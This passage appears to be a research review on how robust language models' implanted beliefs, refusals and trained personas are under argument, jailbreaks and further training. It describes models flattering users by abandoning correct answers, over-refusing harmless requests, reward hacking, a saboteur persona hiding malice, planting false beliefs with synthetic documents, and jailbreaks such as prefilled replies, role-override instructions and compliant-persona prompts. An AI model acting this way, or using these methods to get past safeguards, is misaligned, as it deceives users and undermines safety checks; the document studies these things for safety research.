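The evidence is weak, though. Some of the related statements had only a loose connection to the implanted fact, such as one that schools had updated their science curricula after the discovery of the planet. The probe also assigned the claim about mathematics a probability of 0.68 in the smaller model before any training, which casts doubt on how well it measures belief. The behavioural tests in Llama 3.3 70B are more convincing, but they show only that the model applied each fact in selected situations, not what the fact was connected to.

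### Connection or repetition

An implanted belief usually holds under argument if many varied documents support it, but it stays brittle if it contradicts basic knowledge. Embeddedness can explain both results. The documents support the implanted fact, but the model's other knowledge supports the fact it has to displace. The true law of gravity helps explain orbits, tides and the paths of satellites, whereas little else a model knows depends on how Kansas voted in 2022.

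How often a fact is repeated in the pretraining data could also explain this pattern. That data presumably contains far more text about gravity than about the Kansas vote, so 40,000 documents about gravity would have to counteract more text. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model assigned to the false answer predicted how well the implanted belief did on most measures (r² of nearly 0.6, where 1 would be perfect prediction). That probability could be low because the truth appears often in the training data, because the truth is connected to other knowledge, or both.

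Models came to believe most of the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents strengthened belief in the egregious ones. The variety of documents also mattered. Belief in one egregious fact, about how programmers read comments in code, was 80% when a model was trained once on 40,000 documents, but 50% when it was trained repeatedly on 2,000.

Another experiment comes closer to testing connection. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. The variety of documents hardly affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents applied the fact much more widely. Varied documents seem to connect a fact to more of what a model does.

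However, that experiment measured generality and answers to direct questions, so it doesn't show that variety helps a belief survive a debate. The paraphrases also contained the same supporting story as the varied documents. A better test of embeddedness would compare a well-known fact on which little depends, such as a celebrity's birthday, with a less familiar fact on which much depends. Researchers would need to match the two for how often they appear in the training data, then try to replace both.

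The models also didn't appear to weigh reasons when learning from the documents. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Some documents began with a warning that they were synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The original model recognised the warning when asked, yet including it weakened only the egregious beliefs. Consistency with the story and clear statements of the fact mattered much more than realism. For the plausible facts, this favours the simpler explanation that the model learns whatever many texts consistently imply.

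When the researchers trained a model on chats that instructed it to pretend a false fact was true, the belief did not carry over at all once the instruction was removed. They think the model learned the fact as part of a role, so its ordinary answers did not change. Whatever the mechanism, the number of times a claim appears in training can't be the only thing that determines whether a model believes it.

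### From facts to behaviour

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and say that beliefs about what one ought to do may be different. A refusal isn't true or false, and a model could be quite certain that a chemical is dangerous and still explain how to make it. Training that shapes a model's whole character tests more directly whether embeddedness protects behaviour.

Jose and Stastny partly link the two, because they used versions of the same tests before training their models further. A belief about reward hacking passed those tests but then failed to prevent misalignment, so its robustness in conversation was a poor guide to how it would affect later training.

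The same researchers also tried to create an association the model did not already have. They trained it on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When reinforcement learning then taught the model to hack, it gave consequence-based answers to ethical questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone.

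This resembles the difference between plausible and egregious facts, since training on documents could add something new but did not easily displace what the model had already learned. Jose and Stastny caution that the two associations differ in other ways, including how much pretraining text concerns them. They also used only one model and one training environment. The failed attempt used about 200 million tokens of documents and the successful one about 59 million, so a shortage of text about reward hacking is unlikely to explain the difference.

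Training that makes a belief robust can protect an error just as well as a correct answer. All 24 implanted facts were false, so a model that held firm in the debates was rejecting a correct challenge, which would usually be a fault but counts as resistance in these tests. When known facts contradicted an implanted one, models often defended it by saying that the matter needed a "nuanced understanding".

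Training a model on a false fact can also affect its other knowledge. In the LessWrong post, the average gap between the probabilities of plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 in the 8B model before training, and between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on a false fact. Training on ordinary mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so the false content may not be the cause. Sutradhar and Roger found clearer damage. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became much worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones, even though their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

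## Trained character and attempts to break it

If a behaviour's connections to a model's other dispositions protect it, a refusal that is part of the model's whole character should survive more pressure than an isolated one. Refusals in many open models of 2023 and early 2024 were almost entirely isolated, so they make a useful contrast with later character training.

### Refusals that depend on their first words

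*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with versions of the same models that had no safety training. Over 96% of the trained models' replies to harmful requests opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". The trained and untrained versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of harmful answers, but much more similar ones to the rest.

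A model like this can pass a safety test because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can make harmful replies very unlikely by reducing the chance that the model starts one, while barely changing the chance that it continues one already begun. The model then refuses in ordinary use, but little stops it once a harmful reply gets past the opening words. Llama-2 completed harmful answers 42% of the time when given the first five tokens, and 57% of the time when given forty. Conversely, starting the reply with an apology and a refusal reduced harmful answers from 69% of requests to 2% in a version of Llama-2 without this training.

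Ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't write replies that start to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so it rarely receives the low score that would discourage one.

Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama-2 on 256 "recovery examples", in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal. The two figures above fell from 42% to 3% and from 57% to 4.5%, with little loss of helpfulness. Attacks that use computer search to find odd strings of characters still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 37%.

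Later research has tried to extend the effect of safety training beyond the opening words of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a refusal can fail even after it has begun. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies, and the effect of the training spreads across that assessment.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of teaching refusal to three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. One used plain example answers, another added reasons to the examples, and the third used preference training, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers to the same request. On jailbreak-style requests, the preference-trained models gave harmful answers 3% to 22% of the time, compared with 35% to 48% for the models trained on plain examples.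 The preference training also used a different set of prompts, so the method may not account for the whole gap.

Adding reasons hardly helped on those requests (37% to 45%), a weaker result than in *Refuse without Refusal*, but it did reduce refusals of harmless requests in all three models. No method produced refusals that were both spread across many parts of the network and still easy to correct with small edits, without reducing general ability.

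These results concern refusals in particular models. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, finding that some refusals depend on a few components does not prove that safety training as a whole is just an added filter.

### Training a whole persona

Commercial developers shape their assistants' personas through character training, but they don't publish the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas into each of three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included humorous, poetic and sycophantic assistants, one that puts humanity's flourishing above everything else, and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice.

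For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona, for instance, is that the assistant isn't afraid to tease people gently. A larger model read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts in its usual way. Preference training then taught the small model to favour the in-character answers over its own.

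In the last stage, the small model produced its own training data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on itself in response to prompts, such as a request for a long biography covering its beliefs and values. It also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing the same persona on both sides. The researchers fine-tuned the model on this data, hoping it would learn details of the character that were missing from the constitution.

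To see how broadly the training had affected the models, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told each one to choose one of two traits and adopt it without saying which. Another model judged which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits using Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The constitutions described only desired behaviour, but the models also came to avoid opposing traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on a persona that loves all living things.

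The training therefore changed more than the listed statements, and embeddedness requires this kind of connection. A separate test is needed to determine whether the connection makes a persona harder to dislodge.

### Telling a model to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues had each model answer 500 prompts, then answer them again with an added instruction to break character. One of the eight instructions told the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way true to its "real identity". A classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas then labelled each answer with the persona it most resembled. The researchers compared character training with two other ways of producing a persona, system prompts and activation steering.

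Activation steering alters a model's activations while it is writing. Researchers record the activations when the model shows a trait and when it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with the trait. As the model produces each token, they add some of that direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the direction and α sets how strongly to push. The weights stay the same, and nothing is added to the text the model reads.

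Models given a persona in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Character training gave the best results on average, and the full method did better than preference training alone.

Steering probably held up because the researchers add the same steering vector at every token, whatever the user writes, so an instruction to drop the role doesn't turn it off. Its success is therefore little evidence of whether a persona is embedded. Steering may have failed on Qwen partly because its strength was poorly chosen, and Maiya and colleagues found the strength difficult to set. Steered answers were sometimes so exaggerated that they made no sense. A judge found the character-trained model more coherent than the steered one in 78% of comparisons for Llama, 82% for Gemma and 94% for Qwen.

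The test also favours trained personas for a reason that has little to do with resistance. If training has made sarcasm a model's default, the model can follow an instruction to be true to its real identity by replying sarcastically. The result is good evidence that training changed the default, which a system prompt does not do. It does not show whether the model would stay sarcastic if a user directly asked it to be sincere.

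### Continuing from another model's answer

A second test is closer to the experiments on shallow refusals, because it also presents the model with out-of-character text as if the model had written it. The original model, before character training, answered a user's question. The user then wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue the conversation, either in the standard assistant's voice or by returning to its persona.

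The researchers scored this with F1, which combines two measures of how well the classifier identified each persona. For the sarcastic persona, precision is the share of answers labelled sarcastic that really came from the sarcastic model. Recall is the share of the sarcastic model's answers that received that label. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and low precision or low recall reduces it. For example, a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9 give an F1 of 0.72. Random guessing among 11 equally common personas would score about 0.09.

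| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With the model's own reflections and conversations added | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Even the models given only preference training usually returned to their persona, and the added material made this much more reliable. This fits the embeddedness prediction, since the reflections link a way of speaking to beliefs, values and a self-description.

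However, practice at staying in character over several turns could have produced much of the gain without any self-description, which would be a simpler explanation. The preference data taught the models to answer prompts, whereas the added data included 2,000 long conversations, and this test measures behaviour in the second turn of a conversation. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the data to find out what matters. A group trained on equally long in-character conversations about other subjects would be the most useful comparison.

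*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) applies the approach to decisions instead of tone. Where the training succeeded, models kept their preference for caution when the same decision was presented differently. Gemma models acquired the character much more readily than Qwen models, which also had the lowest scores in the table above. The paper also compares character training with training directly on the benchmark's decisions, which is close to comparing a persona with an isolated habit. Character training did not consistently do better when the stakes changed from money to things like computing time or lives saved.

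### A firm character can be a bad one

The saboteur persona went through the same stages as the loving one, and staying in character counts as success for both on the same tests. The method works whatever the values are, just as training made false facts hold firm in the work on belief depth. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that training on a malicious character produced stronger and more widespread misbehaviour than training on incorrect advice, while leaving general knowledge almost intact.

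The sycophantic persona is an even clearer case because it always agrees with the user. A model that kept to it perfectly would abandon every correct answer that a user disputed, so it would score very well on persona stability but very badly on flip rate.

A model that keeps its trained tone won't necessarily refuse harmful requests, either. Maiya and colleagues asked Llama where to buy steroids, and show its answers before character training and under five of the personas. All six versions declined, but the personas did so in different ways. The paper presents this as a strength of the method, which aims to change manner more than content. But it means that a developer can't infer from high F1 scores whether a character-trained model would resist a jailbreak.

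### Personality traits and harmful requests

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on personality statements that never mention dangerous requests, then measures how often the model complies with such requests. The 66 statements are about traits such as conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The model learns to agree with good descriptions of itself and disagree with bad ones.

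The training also attacks the model from within. For each statement, an algorithm searches for a small change to the activations that would make the model give the wrong answer, such as agreeing that it insults people. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ: the largest loss(f(x) + δ, y) for any δ no bigger than ε

Here θ is the weights, *f(x)* is the activations the statement produces, *y* is the right answer, δ is the disturbance, and ε is the limit on its size. Loss measures how far the model is from giving the right answer.

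Other researchers had already used this technique, latent adversarial training, to teach refusals directly, which allows a rare comparison between a rule and a set of traits under similar training. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered and its score on school-level maths problems.

| Model | Measure | Original | Trained on refusals | Trained on traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
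| Llama 3 8B | Plain harmful requests | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| | Five jailbreak methods | 12–27% | 0–6% | 0–6% |
| | Maths | 75% | 46% | 74% |
| Llama 2 7B | Plain harmful requests | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| | Five jailbreak methods | 7–40% | 0–1% | 6–34% |
| | Maths | 24% | 8% | 24% |

On Llama 3, traits protected against jailbreaks about as well as explicit refusals and reduced the model's ability far less, but on Llama 2 they barely helped. Longer training lowered Llama 2's jailbreak rates to between 1% and 16%, but the model then completed fewer harmless tasks.

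Low compliance could also come from general suspicion. In this first version, the trait-trained model refused 97.3% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 99.6% for the refusal-trained model. Le and colleagues call this better calibrated, but a model that refuses nearly all such requests barely distinguishes them from harmful ones.

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) got better results with a fuller version of this approach. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, they trained Qwen3-8B only to disagree with descriptions of itself as bad. The model then complied with almost no harmful requests, whether they were made plainly or through any of five jailbreak methods. It refused 66% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 53% before training and 99% after refusal training. Some of the protection still came with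 extra suspicion, but much less than in the earlier version.

The method works on more than one kind of model. Mistral-7B, which starts with much weaker safety training, answered 79% of plain harmful requests before this method was applied and 33% afterwards. Jailbreaks that reword a request persuasively still succeeded 17% to 25% of the time, while the other three types of jailbreak almost stopped working.

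It is less clear whether the traits themselves provide the protection. Le and colleagues reversed the answers so that Llama 3 learned to accept bad traits and reject good ones. One jailbreak method then succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 26% on the original model and 6% after normal trait training. This suggests that the content matters. But Merzouk and colleagues found that training on reversed, shuffled or irrelevant statements could also eventually make Qwen resist plain harmful requests, though it severely reduced the model's general ability. Some of those models may have been too damaged to give a useful harmful answer.

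The result is also hard to credit to character alone, because the internal attacks give the model a kind of practice under pressure. Merzouk and colleagues report that larger attacks during training led to more resistance, up to a point. To isolate the effect of character, researchers would need to train on the same statements without the attacks. The experiments so far support the narrower conclusion that training on traits can protect against harmful requests not mentioned in training.

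### Changing the persona in the system prompt

A character can protect a model only while it stays in place, and an ordinary system prompt can replace it. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks against seven mostly older open models in their default state. They then repeated the same attacks after a system prompt gave the model one of five personalities, each based on one of the main traits in personality psychology.

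None of the personas made the models comply with plain harmful requests. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, however, at least one persona increased the attack's success rate. In one case the rate rose from 2% to 58%, and in another it fell from 54% to 2%. Everyday roles such as translator or maths teacher also had an effect. Across 15 of them, the change in one attack's success rate ranged from −10 to +50 percentage points.

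The falls in attack success may be less impressive than the rises. Park and colleagues had tailored each attack to the model's default state, so a new system prompt could have made the attack less effective without making the model any safer. An attacker who knew about the persona could tailor a new attack to it. The rises are harder to dismiss, because the persona made the model more vulnerable to an attack that nobody had designed for that persona.

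No trait was reliably safe. The increase from 2% to 58% came from a *conscientious* persona, and conscientiousness is one of the traits that Latent Personality Alignment trains. On the same model, that persona raised the success rate of a second attack by only 4 points and had no effect on a third. Results also depended on wording. On one model with a default attack success rate of 14%, the original agreeable persona lowered the rate to 6%, but ten paraphrases averaged 18%. The five traits kept the same order of risk when paraphrased, so their meaning had some effect, but meaning alone did not determine whether a persona made the model safer than its default.

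Some attacks change the persona deliberately. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested prompts that assign a model a character likely to comply. These produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time in three open models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. To study why, the researchers recorded activations while the models played 275 roles. They subtracted the average for those roles from the average for the default assistant, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. In two of the models, they then used it to limit how far the persona could move:

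h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the axis and τ is a minimum position along it. The formula moves activations that fall below τ back up to it and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a more selective form of steering because it acts only when the model leaves its usual range. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

Models also drifted from the assistant persona without an attack, especially in conversations about a user's emotional problems or the model's own nature. Drift made harmful answers more likely, though it did not always lead to harm, since an angel persona and a demon persona are about equally far from the assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their persona. Together with the effect of the name Claude on misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, this suggests that safety that depends on a character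 can be lost when the character changes.

One possible remedy is to train the same behaviour under many personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tried this with maths, giving the model a randomly chosen persona for each problem during reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy then ranged from 41% to 49% depending on the persona, compared with 34% to 50% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It also played assigned characters more faithfully. The study did not test refusal, but it suggests that a model can adopt a persona without everything else about its behaviour changing.

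### Training against the character

Khursheed and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far of isolated and connected rules. Rules derived from loyalty to America held up little better than bare rules once reinforcement learning rewarded breaking them. Character training did slow the change in behavior, though. Halfway through training that rewarded harmful answers to disguised requests, the models with a trained character gave such answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end the rates were about equal. But a model whose constitution had no rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule itself can't explain the delay. The rest of the character may have slowed the change, or any extra training may make a new habit slower to learn.

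The character limited how far the damage spread. After the same training, lying barely increased in the character-trained models compared with the original one. Their rules also continued to affect their reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its own. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did not restore their refusals to the earlier level.

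## Whether confidence predicts resistance

People who are certain of an attitude usually defend it better, at least when the attitude is clearly for or against something. If models work the same way, they should change their answers less often when they are confident in them. But "confidence" can mean at least three things in a model, and these often don't match.

### Probability, stated confidence and hedging

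Confidence can mean the probability the network assigns to its answer. A model that gives option B a probability of 0.9 will pick B about nine times in ten when the question is repeated. Confidence can also mean stated confidence, the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. The model produces this like any other text, so it may not match the probability. Models also hedge by writing "probably" or offering two possible answers, often without being asked how sure they are.

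*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared probability with stated confidence. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. They then saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know", a choice the earlier prompts had not mentioned. In four models that did not write a chain of thought, probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

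Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference in AUC averaged 0.16 across eight models, four of which used reasoning. Probability did not reliably predict one better than the other. Kumaran then statistically removed the part of stated confidence that probability could explain. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

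This makes stated confidence the closest of the three to human certainty, which is also a judgement about one's own position and predicts whether a person will act on it. The parallel with the two parts of human certainty, correctness and clarity, is looser. Rating how likely an answer is to be right resembles the sense of correctness, and concentrating probability on one answer is a little like clarity, since the model has a single answer to give. But nobody argued with Kumaran's models, which could only withhold an answer, and that is different from giving in to an opponent.

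Hedging roughly follows stated confidence on average. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed models documents that contradicted facts and had the models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure facts, the average rating was 4.4 when a model kept to the fact and 3.0 when it followed the document. It was 3.7 when the model did neither, which often meant hedging.

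Models differ in how they express uncertainty, though. When a document contradicted an answer about an obscure fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave neither version almost half the time. Llama 4 Maverick did so in only 22% of cases, but in another 47% it followed the document and reported low confidence. A researcher who counted only the responses that gave neither version would miss most of Llama's uncertainty.

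### Four rounds of persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models' confidence under pressure with 1,236 yes-or-no questions: 420 about general facts, 368 about medical research and 448 about whether a text was hate speech. They kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with a probability of at least 95%. This removed 14% of the factual questions but 44% of those on hate speech, where models are less likely to answer with high confidence.

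GPT-4o also wrote the arguments for the wrong answers. In each conversation, the model being tested received at most four messages, which relied on repetition, apparent logic, credible sources or emotion. One set argued that identical twins can be of different sexes, citing invented research from a genetics institute. After each message, the researchers separately asked the original question again and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", so they could detect a changed answer even if its reply sounded firm.

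The table shows robustness, which is 100% minus the share of answers that started right and had become wrong by the fourth round.

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 43% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 58% | 29% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 61% | 17% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45% | 13% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4% | 2% | 5% |

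Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model, changed its answer after an average of 1.1 to 1.4 messages. But size alone doesn't explain resistance, since the smaller Qwen model did better overall than the version ten times its size.

Huang and colleagues also varied the message's source, its wording and how the system prompt described the model. Describing the model as having low self-esteem cut GPT-4o-mini's robustness by 19 percentage points on average. Attributing the message to an authority *raised* Mistral's robustness on general facts from 9% to 27%.

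### Starting confidence and later flips

In a second set of conversations, the models also had to give a confidence score from 0 to 5. The next table shows how many of each model's flips came in the first round and how confident the model was before any persuasion.

| Model | Flips in round 1 | Starting confidence: flipped in round 1 | Flipped in round 4 | Never flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 4.20 | 4.34 | 4.56 |
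| Qwen 2.5-72B | 58% | 4.10 | 4.61 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 67% | 4.22 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 4.57 | 4.98 | 4.91 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 83% | 4.36 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 67% | 4.01 | 3.59 | 2.85 |

Four of the six models fit the prediction, but only weakly. Their starting confidence was a third to half a point higher on answers that never flipped than on answers that flipped in the first round. In three of those four models, starting confidence barely differed between answers that lasted until the fourth round and answers that never flipped. Low starting confidence therefore suggested that an answer might flip immediately, but answers with high starting confidence could still flip later.

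Qwen 2.5-7B shows the reverse pattern, with much lower starting confidence on the answers it kept. Huang and colleagues suggest that this model maintains its beliefs in a fundamentally different way. A simpler explanation is that the averages combine all three subjects. When it had to give scores, Qwen 2.5-7B kept only about 5% of its answers on hate speech, so nearly all the answers it kept were about facts or medicine. If it was generally less confident on those two subjects, the reversal could appear even if higher confidence predicted resistance within each subject.

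Huang and colleagues also report that several models' confidence declined round by round before they changed an answer, so falling confidence could be a useful warning. But for answers that Qwen 2.5-7B changed in the fourth round, its average confidence had risen from 3.59 at the start to 4.04 in round three.

The filter may have hidden part of the relationship between confidence and resistance. It removed questions on which GPT-4o was unsure, which probably included many on which the other models were unsure. A narrow range of confidence makes any such link harder to detect.

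### Asking for a confidence score

Huang and colleagues expected that asking models for a confidence score would make them more resistant, because people who repeatedly express an attitude become surer of it. Instead, average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini lost nearly 19 points on average, and Qwen 2.5-72B did worse in every condition. Huang and colleagues conclude that the request speeds up the loss of correct answers.

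But the effect depends heavily on the model. Mistral gained 36 points on general facts and 23 on medical questions, and Llama 3.2-3B usually improved too. A fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 18 about 12% of the time, so a count of 12 in 18 is weak evidence by itself of a general effect. The individual changes are too large to dismiss, but they support the narrower claim that asking for a score harms some models and helps others.

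The harm may arise because some models treat a question about confidence as a hint that they are wrong. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 math and reasoning problems and then challenged their answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers after "Are you sure?" but only 30 after "You are wrong!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse, abandoning 9 of 131 after the question and 93 after the contradiction. A request for a confidence score could likewise change some models' answers but not others'. Saadat and Nemzer asked for scores in separate conversations, so they did not test whether the request itself makes models change their answers.

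Huang and colleagues propose explanations other than a hint of doubt. Giving a confidence score might bring out uncertainty that would otherwise have no effect, or the extra task might interfere with keeping the answer. To test the second explanation, researchers could ask one group of models for a confidence score and another for an unrelated number, such as how many words the question contains. If only the confidence request made models change their answers, the extra task could not be responsible.

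The comparison with people is also imperfect. People can remember expressing an opinion, but Huang and colleagues left the models' replies out of the conversation, so a model could not see its earlier answers or scores. This omission could matter, because Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* that models became more confident in an answer they had chosen and more resistant to changing it. The same models gave far more weight to advice that opposed their answer than to advice that supported it. A model's confidence before a challenge may therefore be a poor predictor of its confidence afterwards.

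### When stated and internal certainty differ

A model that states more confidence than its probabilities justify might be less resistant to pressure. Qi and Lerman (2026) tested this in *Confident but Conflicted* with 12 health claims. Some were clearly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break bonds in human DNA. Others exaggerated a real effect or stated a reasonable point too absolutely. Four models rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, and each then wrote a claim contradicting its own position.

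The researchers showed each model its counter-claim with a source and some evidence attached. The sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large controlled trial. They measured persuasion as:

trust elasticity = shift towards the counter-claim / (authority × evidence)

Authority and evidence each run from 1 to 4. A one-point shift after a Reddit user cites a pilot study therefore counts 16 times as much as the same shift after the World Health Organization cites a large trial. Models hardly shifted on the clearly false claims, but shifted more on the others.

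For two open models, Qi and Lerman could also read the probabilities and calculate the gap between stated and internal certainty:

gap = C − (1 − H)

C is stated confidence from 0 to 1. H is entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one of the seven ratings and 1 when it is spread evenly across them. For example, a stated confidence of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.4 give a gap of 0.3. The study also measured how much the entropy changed under the challenge.

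In Qwen3.5-9B, a larger gap correlated with larger shifts (r = 0.18), but the change in entropy did not correlate significantly with them. In Llama 3.3-70B, the change in entropy correlated with larger shifts (r = 0.19), but the gap did not. These correlations account for only 3% to 4% of the variation. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 192 data points for each model come from just 12 claims.

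When Qi and Lerman used ranks instead of raw values, the change in entropy became the better indicator in Qwen too (0.33, compared with 0.26 for the gap), so the division between the two models is not clear-cut. Measuring that change also requires challenging the model first, so it cannot be used to predict a flip in advance.

### Confident judges that reverse their decisions

Stated confidence is even less useful when a model always reports high confidence. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge which of two answers to a prompt was better, for 100 pairs of answers. Every confidence score fell between 70 and 100. The judges changed only 2 of 200 decisions when they saw the same prompt again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider.

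The judge reversed 49% of decisions when a challenger favoured the rejected answer, and 74% when the challenger said that experts disagreed with the judge. In a second test, which assigned the challenger's preferred answer regardless of the judge's decision, the judge reversed only 19%. Some of that drop is expected, since many of those challenges would have supported the judge's original choice.

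Every decision had a score of at least 70, so a developer who used that as the threshold for trust would have trusted all of them, including the half that a challenge could overturn. Differences within that narrow range might still be informative. Repeating the question predicted resistance no better, but it was also a poor measure of internal certainty in this experiment. The judges were set to choose the most probable token, so they would usually repeat a decision even if the alternative had been almost as likely.

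When the two judges had initially disagreed, 75% of decisions reversed, compared with 43% when they had agreed. The disagreement group had only 17 pairs, but the result suggests that a second model's opinion may reveal a doubtful judgement better than the first model's own score.

High scores can also make a model's confidence look better informed than it is. Saadat and Nemzer scored models by adding their stated confidence for each correct answer and subtracting it for each wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro was the least affected by their challenges overall and had the highest average score, 69.0 out of 100. But it had answered 169 of the 200 questions correctly, and any model with that record would score exactly 69 by reporting 100% confidence every time. Its resistance is therefore no evidence that well-informed confidence helps a model keep its answer when challenged.

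### How much confidence can predict

The study of contradicting documents appears to support the prediction better. In six of the eight model versions that Jeripity Venkata tested, higher stated confidence correlated with keeping the original fact, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.23. In both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was close to zero.

Jeripity Venkata thinks Claude's confidence scores reflect the wording of the instruction more than what the model knows. When told to rely on its own knowledge, Claude often followed the document anyway and reported high confidence. But in an analysis of obscure facts that included this instruction, Claude's confidence predicted its choice quite strongly (0.59). The overall correlation may instead be weakened by another instruction, which told the models to answer only from the document. A high score then means confidence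 in the document, so including those answers would lower the correlation even if a model's scores were otherwise informative.

With those answers and the famous facts left out, the correlation for GPT-4o was 0.73. That is strong, but the models gave their scores after reading the document and writing out their reasoning, just before their final answers. By then the answer may have been effectively settled, and the score may simply reflect that. This would agree with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence is closely tied to whether a model will keep its answer. Testing the certainty prediction requires confidence measured *before* the challenge, and the starting scores that Huang and colleagues collected were much less informative.

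Li and colleagues' AUC of 0.57 is for predicting whether answers were correct, so it doesn't settle whether confidence predicts resistance. The strongest support comes from a structural measure: Yang and colleagues found that models rarely abandoned their answers on puzzles they could reliably solve. But a model that reliably solves a puzzle can also check the challenger's answer, so knowledge may explain this result better than confidence does.

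### Certainty about a mixed attitude

In people, certainty makes a one-sided attitude harder to change and a mixed one easier to change. If the same were true of models, pooling one-sided and mixed answers could produce a correlation near zero between confidence and resistance, even if confidence strongly affected both kinds. That might explain some of the weak results, but none of these experiments tests it.

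Qi and Lerman come closest to testing this. Their gap measure is large when a model states high confidence but spreads its probability over several ratings, which is a little like being sure of a mixed opinion. On the overstated claims, Qwen's gap correlated with the size of its shifts (0.45), as the human finding would suggest. But on the clearly false claims the correlation was −0.41, and Llama showed no clear relationship on any kind of claim.

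Even the positive result is ambiguous, because the gap grows both when stated confidence rises and when the probabilities become more evenly spread. Mixed answers could be easier to shift regardless of stated confidence. Spread-out probabilities also may not indicate ambivalence, since they could be split between "agree" and "strongly agree".

The experiments on people avoided this problem by varying certainty and ambivalence separately. Researchers could do something similar by giving models either one-sided or mixed reviews of an invented department store. They could then tell some models that their assessment of the store had proved reliable and others that it had not, check that this changed the models' stated confidence, and argue against the assessment. The models would match the human pattern if higher confidence made them change their assessment less often after one-sided reviews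 and more often after mixed ones.

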